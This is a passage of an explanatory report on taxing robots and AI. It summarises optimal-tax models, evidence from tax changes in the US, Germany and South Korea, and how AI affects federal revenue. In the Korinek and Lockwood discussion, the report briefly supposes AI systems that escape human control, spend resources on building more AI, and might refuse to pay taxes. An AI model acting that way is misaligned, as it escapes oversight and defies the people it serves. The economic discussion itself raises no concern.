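|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older workers cannot change occupation, and the tax office cannot see occupations | 5.1% in the decade from 2018 | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero from 2048 |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen wage gaps that income tax only partly offsets | 1–3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
| Thuemmel, 2018 version | As above, with routine workers in the middle | 1.8%, or 0.86% with switching | Close to zero as robots become cheap |
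| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over ten years | About zero by year 25 |

All four taxes are small. At the highest rate in the table, the tax on a $100,000 robot would be $7,000. Raising money is not the tax's main purpose in any of the models. The rates are for the total tax on robots, including existing taxes. Rebelo and colleagues estimate that the American system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8 per cent after the 2017 reform.

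### A levy on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms automate more than is good even for their owners. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker then has less to spend, and every firm in the market shares the lost sales.

In their model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks, *α*, to automate. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of AI. It also reduces spending in the market by *ℓ*, of which the firm itself loses only *ℓ*/*N*. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the extra cost of setting up the next one is *kα*. The firm keeps automating until the gain from one more task is zero:

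*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

If all the firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier, where *s* − *ℓ* − *kα* = 0.

A tax on profits at rate *t* does not change a firm's decision. The firm keeps (1 − *t*) of every gain and bears (1 − *t*) of every loss, so its condition becomes:

(1 − *t*)(*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*) = 0

Dividing both sides by (1 − *t*) gives the original equation. A levy of *τ* on each automated task remains in the equation:

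*s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0

A tax of *τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, so the firm stops where the binding agreement would have stopped it.

Suppose there are seven firms, and a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Displaced workers replace $30 of each $100 in lost pay and would have spent half of the other $70 in this market, so *ℓ*, the spending lost per automated task, is $35. If *k* is $100, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if each automated only 35 per cent. A levy of $30 per automated task reduces automation to 35 per cent, while a profit tax at any rate below 100 per cent leaves it at 65 per cent.

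The profit tax cancels out for the same reason that a cash-flow tax leaves the marginal machine worth buying. Economists usually regard that as an advantage, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard it as a failure because they think firms are already making the wrong choice. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, *ℓ* would be negative and the best levy would become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

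The model's weak point is its treatment of the money that firms save. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the market. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of them there, the excess automation shrinks. Firms in the model also keep producing the same quantity of goods, and the price falls until buyers take them all. Buyers therefore gain part of what the firms lose, but the model's totals for wages and profits do not include that gain. Spending that leaves one market may also support jobs in another. If spending falls across the economy, a government can raise it without taxing machines, as Keynes's followers argued in the 1930s.

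### When AI replaces office workers

The robot models assume that machines replace lower-paid routine workers and help better-paid ones, but AI may do the opposite. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that ordinary machines raise cognitive pay relative to manual pay while AI lowers it.

As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the government wants to help manual workers without tempting cognitive workers to cut their hours and claim the same help. AI narrows the wage gap, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines. If AI pushes cognitive pay far enough below manual pay, cognitive workers need the help, and manual workers might cut their hours to claim it. The best policy is then to tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines.

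Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Workers in the model cannot change occupation, so this description is an interpretation of the wages at which the subsidy turns into a tax. The economists do not estimate how large the tax should be. They find that adding a universal basic income (an equal payment to everyone) would not alter the pattern.

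Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, are less favourable to AI taxes. They treat AI as something that workers build. As it improves, pay rises fastest for the engineers who build it and falls for the people it replaces. They prefer to tax the engineers and compensate the displaced workers, because a tax on AI itself would slow its adoption.

How the tax on engineers should change over time depends on its aim. If the government only wants to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax first rises and later falls, because the economy grows faster than the cost of compensation. If it wants them to share equally in the gains, the tax has to keep rising. When one company controls AI, the government can also tax its monopoly profits. These profits are too small to pay for compensation at first but become sufficient as AI improves.

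This preference for taxing wages follows from assuming that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax rate and that the government can tax engineers differently from other workers. In the robot models, income tax discourages work and cannot distinguish between occupations, which is why they include a robot tax.

### Taxing an economy with little human work

Korinek and Lockwood consider a much larger change, in which machines can do almost all economically valuable work. They divide it into two stages.

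In stage one, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. A 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 per cent of national income when the labour share is 60 per cent, and 3 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue, with equal payments to everyone to make the system progressive.

A consumption tax at a constant rate does not compound over time as a tax on saving does. If the rate is 25 per cent, a saver loses a fifth of her purchasing power whether she spends her money today or in 40 years. People who already own capital also pay the tax when they spend it, but owners who reinvested nearly all their income would pay little for a long time. Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on the normal return as a supplement where consumption taxes are hard to collect.

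By the same logic, they would tax AI in stage one only when consumers use it. A token tax is a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes. Lockwood would apply this tax when someone uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not when someone uses it for an advertising campaign, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, which excerpts a column by Peter Coy. Taxes on robots or computing power would raise the cost of production, as the tax on chair-making machines did.

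In stage two, AI systems act on their own and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. A consumption tax would then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

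This tax falls on the value of the capital rather than its income. If AI capital worth $1,000 billion would grow by 10 per cent in a year, the tax takes $40 billion for people, or two-fifths of the year's return, and leaves growth of 6 per cent. That is a far larger share than any of the robot taxes would take. The result differs from stage one because the capital is now assumed to serve human consumption only if the government taxes it.

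In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) argues that these tax changes are less radical than they sound, because most rich countries already tax consumption and capital income. He also thinks that taxing capital helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that theorists overlook. If AI made its owners enormously rich, that benefit could outweigh the loss of some investment, especially in an economy with plenty of everything.

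Weinzierl is more worried about the people who lose their work, and he doubts a basic income would be enough for them. He suggests using revenue from consumption taxes to subsidise many kinds of work, including work that matters to people but pays little today. He also questions whether anyone could tax AI systems that humans no longer controlled, since they might refuse to pay.

### If capital replaces labour

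In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for taxing capital broadly, without waiting for AI to escape human control. According to excerpts on TaxProf Blog, the usual objection is that workers need machines to be productive, so a tax that reduces investment also lowers wages. Trammell and Patel think advanced AI and robotics will undermine that objection.

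In the earlier example, a tax on capital hurt workers because it left each of them with less equipment. That link disappears if machines can work alone. A warehouse that needs no staff pays no wages whether it has 100 robots or 1,000. The tax would still slow growth by reducing investment. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 5 is about a third smaller after 40 years. But people who own no capital might accept a smaller economy if they received a share of it.

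Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that the conventional view remains correct as long as robots do not do all the work. While people still do some essential work, more equipment can make that work more valuable. Trammell and Patel's tax, designed for full automation, could therefore reduce wages if a government introduced it too early.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) favour broad capital taxes once AI can perform every essential task. They expect owners of computing hardware and robots to receive almost all income by then. They cite figures from Trammell and Patel that put the American Gini coefficient at 42 for incomes before redistribution, but already at 75 for wealth and above 90 for holdings of public shares. They recommend either giving everyone a stake in capital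 or taxing capital to fund a basic income.

Their framework leaves out, by design, how people decide what to save and invest. It can show which policies would reduce inequality, but not how much a capital tax would slow growth, which was Chamley and Judd's main concern. Korinek and Lockwood include saving, and prefer to tax consumption as long as people remain the main consumers.

In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer examine which tax policy workers would choose. In their model, a majority of voters would tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and use the money for a partial basic income paid to workers. Judd, by contrast, had found that even a government devoted to workers should eventually stop taxing capital.

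Much of Albrecht's disagreement with Trammell and Patel is about how easily capital can replace labour. In Allen's model of industrial Britain, substitution was difficult, and more capital eventually raised wages. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make substitution so easy that more capital would no longer raise wages. The case for taxing rent depends much less on who is right, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend such taxes at every stage.

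## What happened when taxes on companies and equipment changed

In the 2010s American taxes took about 25.5 per cent of what employers spent on workers, but only about 10 per cent of the return on equipment and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated these rates in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* and concluded that the tax system encouraged firms to replace people with machines. The rate on equipment and software had been about 20 per cent in 2000, and a 2017 reform cut it further, to about 5 per cent. Several studies of tax changes have since examined whether such cuts reduced employment and who gained from them.

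### The tax on a worker and the tax on a machine

For labour, Acemoglu and colleagues compared what an employer spends with what the worker receives. Suppose an employer spends $50,000 on a worker, with $45,000 going to salary and $5,000 to health insurance and pension contributions. A payroll tax of 15.3 per cent and an average income tax of about 10 per cent take roughly $11,400 of the salary. Workers value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents, so the benefits are worth $1,750 less to them than the employer spends. These losses total 26 per cent of the employer's spending. Including the public benefits that people give up when they find work raises the estimate to 33.5 per cent.

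For a machine, the calculation compares the return it must earn before tax with the return that investors need after tax. A simplified version, which leaves out shareholders' own taxes, is:

required return = (*r* + *d*) × (1 − *at*) / (1 − *t*) − *d*

Here *r* is the return investors need, *d* is the share of the machine's value that wears out each year, *t* is the tax rate on profits, and *a* is the present value of the tax deductions for each dollar the machine costs. The effective tax rate is the share of the required return that goes in tax. The table uses assumed values of 5 per cent for *r*, 15 per cent for *d* and 21 per cent for *t*.

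| How the firm deducts the cost | Present value of deductions per dollar | Required return | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the machine wears out | $0.75 | 6.3% | 21% |
| Somewhat faster | $0.85 | 5.8% | 14% |
| All at once (full expensing) | $1.00 | 5.0% | 0% |
| All at once, with a loan whose interest is also deductible | $1.00 | 4.0% | −27% |

Acemoglu and colleagues averaged such rates across types of business and sources of finance, and included the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay, which keep their estimate above zero under full expensing. About half of the fall since 2000 came from faster deductions, which Congress introduced in 2002 to stimulate the economy. Commercial buildings once faced a lower rate than equipment but now face a higher one, because firms must deduct the cost of buildings slowly.

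The 2017 law allowed full expensing for only a few years, after which the immediate deduction began to shrink. A 2025 law made full expensing permanent, as Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. This should keep the tax rate on equipment and software near 5 per cent, as calculated by the method of Acemoglu and colleagues. The 2025 law also extends expensing to factory buildings.

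### Is capital undertaxed?

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel (2026) argues that expensing is equal treatment for machines rather than a subsidy. He points out that companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them.

Wamhoff and colleagues disagree, and compare a firm that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the first firm saves $105,000 in tax at once and the second saves $10,500 a year. If the first firm pays cash, Michel is right, because it spends all the money at the start and both firms get back 21 per cent of each payment. If it borrows, it receives the whole tax saving before it has repaid the loan, and it can usually deduct the interest too. Most of the bias towards machines therefore comes from combining expensing with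 interest deductions, which Wamhoff and colleagues also want to limit.

Employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on machines. Michel argues that this does not make workers more expensive to hire, because they bear the tax through lower pay. That is plausible where wages can adjust, but an employer who already pays the legal minimum cannot cut wages to offset the tax.

Michel also puts the top federal tax rate on corporate profits at roughly 40 per cent, because a company pays 21 per cent and its shareholders pay up to 23.8 per cent on what is left. The top rate on wages is 40.8 per cent, and the average federal rate on labour is 17 per cent. These figures can be correct even if the effective rate on new equipment is 5 per cent. That low rate affects whether a firm buys a machine that is only just worth having, while profit above the normal return is still taxed at close to the full 21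 per cent.

However, the 40 per cent figure overstates the tax on most shares. By 2018 American households directly owned only 37 per cent of corporate equity, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that funds and accounts exempt from further tax held the rest. Heirs also pay no income tax on gains that built up before the owner's death.

The 5 per cent figure has weaknesses too. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick noted that expensing reduces tax payments now but increases them later, and he doubted that the estimates fully allowed for this. He also questioned Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the supply of capital grows by only 0.65 per cent when investors keep 1 per cent more of their return, and cited other estimates of between 6 and 14 per cent. If the true response is that large, a low tax on capital is much easier to defend.

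### Who bears a corporate tax

American states set different tax rates on company profits and different rules for dividing up the profits of companies that operate in several states. *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (Suárez Serrato and Zidar, 2016) uses changes in both to compare local areas over ten-year periods. Cutting the tax rate from 5 to 4 per cent raises the share of profit that companies keep by roughly 1 per cent. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a 1 per cent rise in that share increased employment by 3.5 per cent and wages by 0.8 per cent.

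Landowners received between 25 and 30 per cent of the benefit, because rents rose as firms and people moved in. Workers received 30 to 35 per cent and the owners of firms about 40 per cent. Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) later found that the model used to estimate these shares omitted an effect of firms' choice of location. With their correction, the owners' share is closer to 25 per cent.

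German municipalities provide a cleaner test because they set their own business tax rates, while national law defines the profit they tax. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2018) examined 6,800 changes in these rates over 20 years, comparing wages before and after each change with wages in municipalities that kept their rates the same. Workers bore about half of the tax, and low-skilled, young and female workers bore a disproportionate share of that.

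A company can avoid a local tax by investing in the next town, but to avoid a national tax it has to invest abroad. If a national tax therefore drives away less investment, workers should bear less of it, so estimates based on local taxes probably overstate how much of a national tax falls on wages.

The 2017 reform cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent. Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax*, used tax records to compare companies that pay corporate tax with similar businesses whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits and received a smaller tax cut. Investment and employment grew faster at the companies that pay corporate tax. Earnings also grew faster there, but only for executives and other workers in the best-paid tenth of each firm.

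| Share of the tax or tax cut, per cent | US states | German municipalities | 2017 US tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of firms | 40 | About 50 | 56 |
| Workers | 30–35 | About 50 | 44 |
| of whom executives | – | – | 12 |
| of whom other highly paid workers | – | – | 32 |
| of whom everyone else | – | – | 0 |
| Landowners | 25–30 | – | – |

The last column shows why "workers bear part of the corporate tax" can be misleading. Workers as a group received 44 per cent of the gain, yet nine-tenths of employees received no detectable pay rise. In the German results, by contrast, the lowest-paid lost most. German unions often bargain for whole groups of workers, which may explain some of the difference. The American study covers only the first few years, and new investment may take longer to raise ordinary pay.

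*Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) estimated that the cut would raise average earnings by less than $750 a year per worker in the long run. The president's economic advisers had predicted $4,000 to $9,000 per household. Corporate tax revenue fell by about 40 per cent at first. The small gain for ordinary workers suggests that a moderate increase in the rate would also cost them little, although firms may not respond to increases and cuts in the same way.

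### Does expensing cost jobs?

In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) found that employment rose in the American counties where firms gained most from faster tax deductions for equipment after 2002. If cheaper machines mainly replaced people, employment should have fallen there. Immediate deductions are worth most to industries that would otherwise have to deduct the cost of their equipment over many years, so counties with more of these industries gained more from the policy. A county a quarter of the way from the top of a ranking by exposure to the policy had 3.3 per cent more investment and 2 per cent more employment than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, but no higher pay per worker.

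*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to individual factories, using confidential census records. Factories that gained most from the policy increased investment by about 16 per cent and employment by about 8 per cent relative to others. Again, average pay did not rise. Cheaper equipment lowered costs, so factories produced more and needed more people, especially on the production line.

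The two studies measure employment differently. A factory can grow by taking customers from a nearby rival, which adds no jobs to the area. A county's total employment accounts for such local losses and includes the shop jobs that factory workers' spending supports. Both studies found more jobs, so expensing is unlikely to have reduced manufacturing employment, at least in the places that used it most.

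Some workers may still have lost out. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, studied firms that gained as states adopted another expensing rule. These firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers, but employed fewer people in routine jobs. This is hard to reconcile with the growth in production jobs that Curtis and colleagues found, though the studies cover different firms, and much routine work takes place in offices rather than factories.

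Acemoglu and colleagues can accept that expensing created jobs, because expensing applies to almost all equipment. A forklift makes a warehouse worker more productive, while a self-checkout machine may replace a cashier and save the shop very little. Their proposed automation tax would apply only to machines like the self-checkout, which do tasks a person could do almost as cheaply. The Tax Foundation objects that this example leaves out the useful work a cashier can do elsewhere.

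It would also be difficult to write a law that separates machines that replace people from machines that help them. Zwick described how consultants already help firms relabel parts of new buildings as equipment so that the firms can deduct the cost sooner. Taxing the two kinds of machine differently would give firms another reason to relabel what they buy.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

No country has adopted a general tax on robots, but South Korea has made them more expensive through its tax system. Since 2002 firms there have been able to subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, in addition to deducting the cost from their profits as usual. In 2018 the government reduced this credit for all but small firms.

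| Tax credit, per cent of equipment cost | Small firms | Medium-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2017 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| From 2018 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

For a medium-sized firm, a $100,000 robot cost $95,000 after the old credit and $97,000 after the new one, an increase of about 2 per cent. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun 2026) evaluates the change in a chapter written with four other researchers. After the reform, robot installations in Korea fell more in industries with a larger share of affected firms. The chapter also compares Korea with Japan, which has a similar income per person and uses many robots too. Annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30 per cent after the reform relative to the same industries in Japan.

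A 30 per cent fall is a very large response to a 2 per cent price increase. Braun considers it broadly consistent with other research, because the lost credit was worth slightly more than an immediate deduction of 40 per cent of a machine's cost. When Germany ended a deduction of that kind, investment fell by 17 to 20 per cent. But the Korean estimate is imprecise. When the researchers measured the change in numbers of robots rather than percentages, they could not rule out zero effect. The comparison with Japan also cannot separate the effect of losing the credit from the effect of problems that only Korean manufacturers faced.

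The researchers also compared affected firms with similar small, independent firms that kept the full credit. They had no figures for robots at this level, so they used total investment in fixed assets. Affected firms reduced it by about 3 per cent of their total assets, which is half of what the average firm in the sample invested. The results differed sharply with firms' access to money:

- **Firms short of finance** cut investment by about 5 per cent of their assets and did not detectably change the number of people they employed.
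- **Firms with easier access to finance** kept investing as much as before and employed about 4 per cent more people. Their wage bills did not clearly rise, so the new jobs were probably low-paid.

Across all affected firms, the change in employment was too small to distinguish from zero. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version that affected firms had increased employment, but the full results support this only for the second group. In a separate study, Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) found that employment rose by 3.8 per cent at firms with yearly revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (about $40–150 million), while earnings per worker fell. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites the study by Kang, Lee and Quach as evidence that such a policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

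Sales and profits rose at the firms with easier access to finance, and Braun concludes that the old credit had led them to buy too many robots. These increases are suggestive, but a further test could not show whether changes in investment caused them, because the reform did not measurably change these firms' total investment.

Other policies probably contributed to the results. The new government wanted to reduce inequality and tax breaks for big companies, so it also cut credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research. Kang and colleagues found that almost a quarter of large manufacturers used the automation credit. If only a quarter of the affected firms had reacted, each would have had to cut investment by about 12 per cent of its assets to produce the average fall. Firms that used the credit probably invested more than others, but a cut of that size is still hard to attribute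 to a 2 per cent change in the price of some of their equipment.

People also disagree about whether to call the reform a robot tax. When the government announced it in 2017, Yoon reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that it might slow automation. According to WARC, a marketing information company, an industry source told the same newspaper that the reform was not a direct tax on robots but could be seen as a similar policy. Large firms still received a 1 per cent credit for automation after 2018, and the credit also covered computers, automated warehouses and machinery for making computer chips. Economists find the case useful because, for a firm deciding whether to buy a robot, losing a credit worth 2 per cent of the price has the same effect as paying a new 2 per cent tax.

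The ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes robot taxes, cites the fall in installations as a warning, but wrongly reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 per cent. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion article that also opposes taxing automation, gives the correct rates. Critics and supporters of a robot tax can both cite the Korean evidence, since robot purchases fell and some firms hired more people.

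### Automation and tax revenue in Europe

Supporters of robot taxes often argue that automation will leave governments short of money, because machines pay no income tax or social contributions. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2021), in *Automation and Taxation*, tested this for 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. They divided tax revenue into three parts:

revenue = tax rate on labour × wages + tax rate on capital × capital income + tax rate on goods × sales

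Automation can reduce revenue from taxes on wages and increase revenue from taxes on profits and sales. Suppose the tax rates are 30 per cent on wages, 20 per cent on profits and 15 per cent on sales. If a factory's wage bill falls by €100, its profits rise by €80 and its sales rise by €40, the government loses €30 and gains €22. If sales rise by €100 instead, the government gains €31, which is €1 more than it loses.

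Before 2008, countries where robots spread faster collected less tax, as income from both labour and capital fell. After 2008 this effect disappeared. Computers and communications equipment had no detectable effect on total revenue in either period. Before 2008, they reduced employment but raised wages enough to increase total labour income, and the tax burden shifted from capital towards labour.

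Total taxes in these countries were 36.4 per cent of GDP in 1995 and 37 per cent in 2016. Hötte and colleagues conclude that fears about public finances are short-sighted if they are based only on the early years of a technology. But governments can raise tax rates or introduce new taxes when a source of revenue weakens, so automation may have reduced revenue from existing taxes even though the total was stable. The 2008 financial crisis also makes it hard to tell whether robots became less harmful to revenue or the crisis hid their effect, although the researchers tested for this.

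Their findings about the mix of taxes are less certain. They attribute 35 per cent of revenue in 2016 to taxes on capital, but taxes on profits and property raised only about 15 per cent across OECD countries in 2017. Their figure therefore probably includes much of the personal income tax, which people pay mostly on wages.

### From small changes to large ones

The Korean credit changed the price of a robot by about 2 per cent, which is too small a change to show how a 10 per cent tax would affect purchases. If each 2 per cent price rise cut purchases by 30 per cent of their original level, the tax would cut them by 150 per cent, which is impossible. If each rise instead cut the remaining purchases by 30 per cent, the tax would cut the total by 83 per cent, but the Korean data do not show whether this is realistic.

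Comparisons between places also cannot measure effects that reach everyone. Suppose a tax break raises employment by 3 per cent in some counties and 1 per cent in the rest. A researcher would find a difference of 2 percentage points, but the same difference would appear if jobs only moved, with a gain of 1 per cent in some counties and a loss of 1 per cent in others. This may not matter much for a small policy, but a tax large enough to fund a major social programme could change interest rates, wages and prices across the whole country, including in the places used for comparison.

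Large taxes can also provoke responses that small ones do not. If moving a data centre abroad costs $50 million, a company will not move it to save $5 million in tax, but it may do so to save $100 million. Studies of small tax changes would therefore find no relocation, even though a large tax might cause it.

The American factories that hired more people when equipment became cheaper still needed workers to run the machines. A study of bonus deductions between 2002 and the early 2010s therefore cannot show how firms would respond to a technology that needs hardly any staff. A tax break for such technology could reduce employment even as output grew.

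## What AI does to government revenue

When a firm replaces an employee with AI, the government loses the taxes on that person's wage. The firm's saving may become profit, which is often taxed at a lower rate, or something the government does not tax. Revenue can therefore fall while output grows.

### Replacing an $80,000 job

An American job that pays $80,000 a year yields $12,240 in payroll tax at the combined rate of 15.3 per cent. A single worker with no special deductions also pays about $8,800 in federal income tax, for a total of roughly $21,000.

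Suppose the employer replaces this worker with AI services that cost $10,000 a year. It can no longer deduct the wage, so the $70,000 it saves may become taxable profit. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, the government collects $14,700. The firm also saves its half of the payroll tax, which would add about $1,300 to its corporate tax. Even so, federal revenue falls by about $5,000.

Other uses of the money change the result.

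| What happens to the $70,000 | Federal tax on it in the first year |
|---|---|
| The firm keeps it as taxable American profit | $14,700 |
| The firm pays tax and gives the rest to a shareholder in the top tax bracket | about $27,900 |
| Competition forces the firm to cut its prices by $70,000 | $0 |
| The firm buys equipment and deducts the cost at once | $0 |
| A foreign AI supplier charges $70,000 more and earns it as profit abroad | usually $0 |
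| A loss-making American AI supplier charges $70,000 more, and its shares rise | $0 |

A price cut makes customers better off, but the US federal government has no general tax on what they spend. It recovers some revenue only if their spending raises other people's wages or profits. A country with VAT would also collect tax when customers spent the money they saved on other goods. A company that buys equipment instead of cutting prices mostly delays its tax.

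The last row resembles the current position of the largest AI developers. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Their shareholders can still grow much richer as share prices rise, but they owe no tax on those gains until they sell.

The dividend in the second row raises more revenue than the lost job did, because the shareholder pays 23.8 per cent on what remains after corporate tax. Most owners pay less. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective rate of 9 per cent on capital gains, because many owners delay selling and heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherited. At that rate, corporate and shareholder taxes would together take about $19,700 of the $70,000, slightly less than the government collected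 from the job.

The worker's next job affects government revenue about as much as the tax on the firm's profit. If she finds work at $60,000, the government collects about $14,200 in federal taxes on that job and $14,700 from the firm, almost $8,000 more in total than before. If she finds nothing, the government collects no tax on her wages and pays her unemployment benefits, typically about half her old wage, up to a cap.

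Suppose a government taxes income from work at 25 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. If 60 per cent of the country's income comes from work, the government collects $21 of every $100. If that share falls to 50 per cent, it collects $20, so the economy must grow by 5 per cent before revenue returns to its old level.

### How much revenue comes from work

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. Ramzanali repeats the figure and cites them for it. They start from payroll taxes, which supply about 36 per cent of revenue, and individual income tax, which supplies about 49 per cent. Roughly a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income, and they count the rest as tax on labour:

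36 + (0.8 × 49) = 75 per cent

The sum is correct, but it treats retirement income as labour income. A pensioner who draws on a fund invested in shares will keep paying tax even if AI replaces every worker, and may pay more if share prices rise. However, some business income is really pay for the owner's work. A narrower measure, counting only the income and payroll taxes that employers and others withhold before paying people, came to 67 per cent of federal receipts between October 2025 and April 2026. A reasonable estimate is therefore that between two-thirds and three-quarters of revenue depends on work.

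Most other rich countries depend less on taxing work than the United States does because they collect more from consumption. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, bring in a little over two-fifths of public revenue. Applying Korinek and Lockwood's method to the OECD averages for 2017 gives a share of about 46 per cent. These figures include local taxes, whereas the American figure covers only the federal government. American states and towns rely heavily on sales and property taxes, so including their revenue would narrow the gap.

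### What the figures show so far

The American labour share began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes, two decades before generative AI came into wide use. Michel denies that the share is unusually low. He subtracts taxes and depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, from national income and finds that workers receive close to their long-run average of 69 per cent of what remains. His measure is useful for judging tax revenue because firms also subtract depreciation before they pay tax on profits. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This growth is healthy but well below the boom that some projections assume.

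Evidence on jobs is also mixed. Riedl reports in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (2026) that mass layoffs had not appeared by June 2026, although some industries had fewer entry-level openings. A firm that stops hiring graduates reduces future tax revenue without laying anyone off, so the effect would appear slowly. Korinek and Lockwood wrote in January that weak job figures might be related to AI, but that this was not yet clear.

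Dynan and colleagues cite a study by Manning and Aguirre on how easily people in different occupations could find other work. Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be better able to do so than others, but millions of exposed people would still struggle, many in clerical and administrative jobs. The study estimates how vulnerable these workers are and does not measure how many have already lost their jobs.

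Tax receipts do not yet show a loss of wages. The table uses figures from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) for October to April, the first seven months of the American fiscal year.

| Federal receipts, October to April, $ billion | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 1,681 | 1,760 | +5% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,018 | 1,071 | +5% |
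| Corporate income taxes | 255 | 197 | −23% |
| Customs duties | 59 | 190 | +220% |
| Other | 97 | 102 | +5% |
| Total | 3,110 | 3,320 | +7% |

Small changes in the payroll tax figure are hard to interpret because employers send the Treasury income tax and payroll tax together, and officials first estimate the split, then correct it later. In 2024 they moved $34 billion from one category to the other, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) for the previous fiscal year. The combined total withheld from pay is a better guide. It grew by 6 per cent in the first three months of the 2026 fiscal year but by only 3 per cent over the first seven. AI could have contributed to the slowdown, but so could Congress's 2025 income tax cuts.

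Corporate tax receipts fell much more sharply, and were still down by 24 per cent, or $86 billion, after nine months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributes the fall to the larger deductions for investment in the 2025 tax law, which outweighed underlying growth in receipts. Data centres contain a lot of equipment that qualifies for these deductions, so AI has probably already reduced corporate tax receipts through spending on machines rather than through lost wages.

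The largest technology companies pay low tax rates for this and other reasons. Ramzanali cites estimates from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that put effective federal rates at 7.9 per cent for Alphabet, 3.6 per cent for Meta, 2.4 per cent for Microsoft and 1.4 per cent for Amazon. Together with the chip designer Nvidia, these companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, part of which is tax deferred to later years.

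Monthly budget figures do not separate capital gains from other income. The nearest substitute is the income and payroll tax that people pay directly rather than through withholding. Net of refunds, these payments rose by 11 per cent between October and April. Rising AI shares may have contributed, but the payments also include tax on income from partnerships, rents and self-employment.

Federal receipts grew by only 3 per cent in fiscal year 2026, to a record $5.40 trillion. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that the government had to refund $145 billion in tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down many of them. Refunds that large could hide any effect AI had on total revenue.

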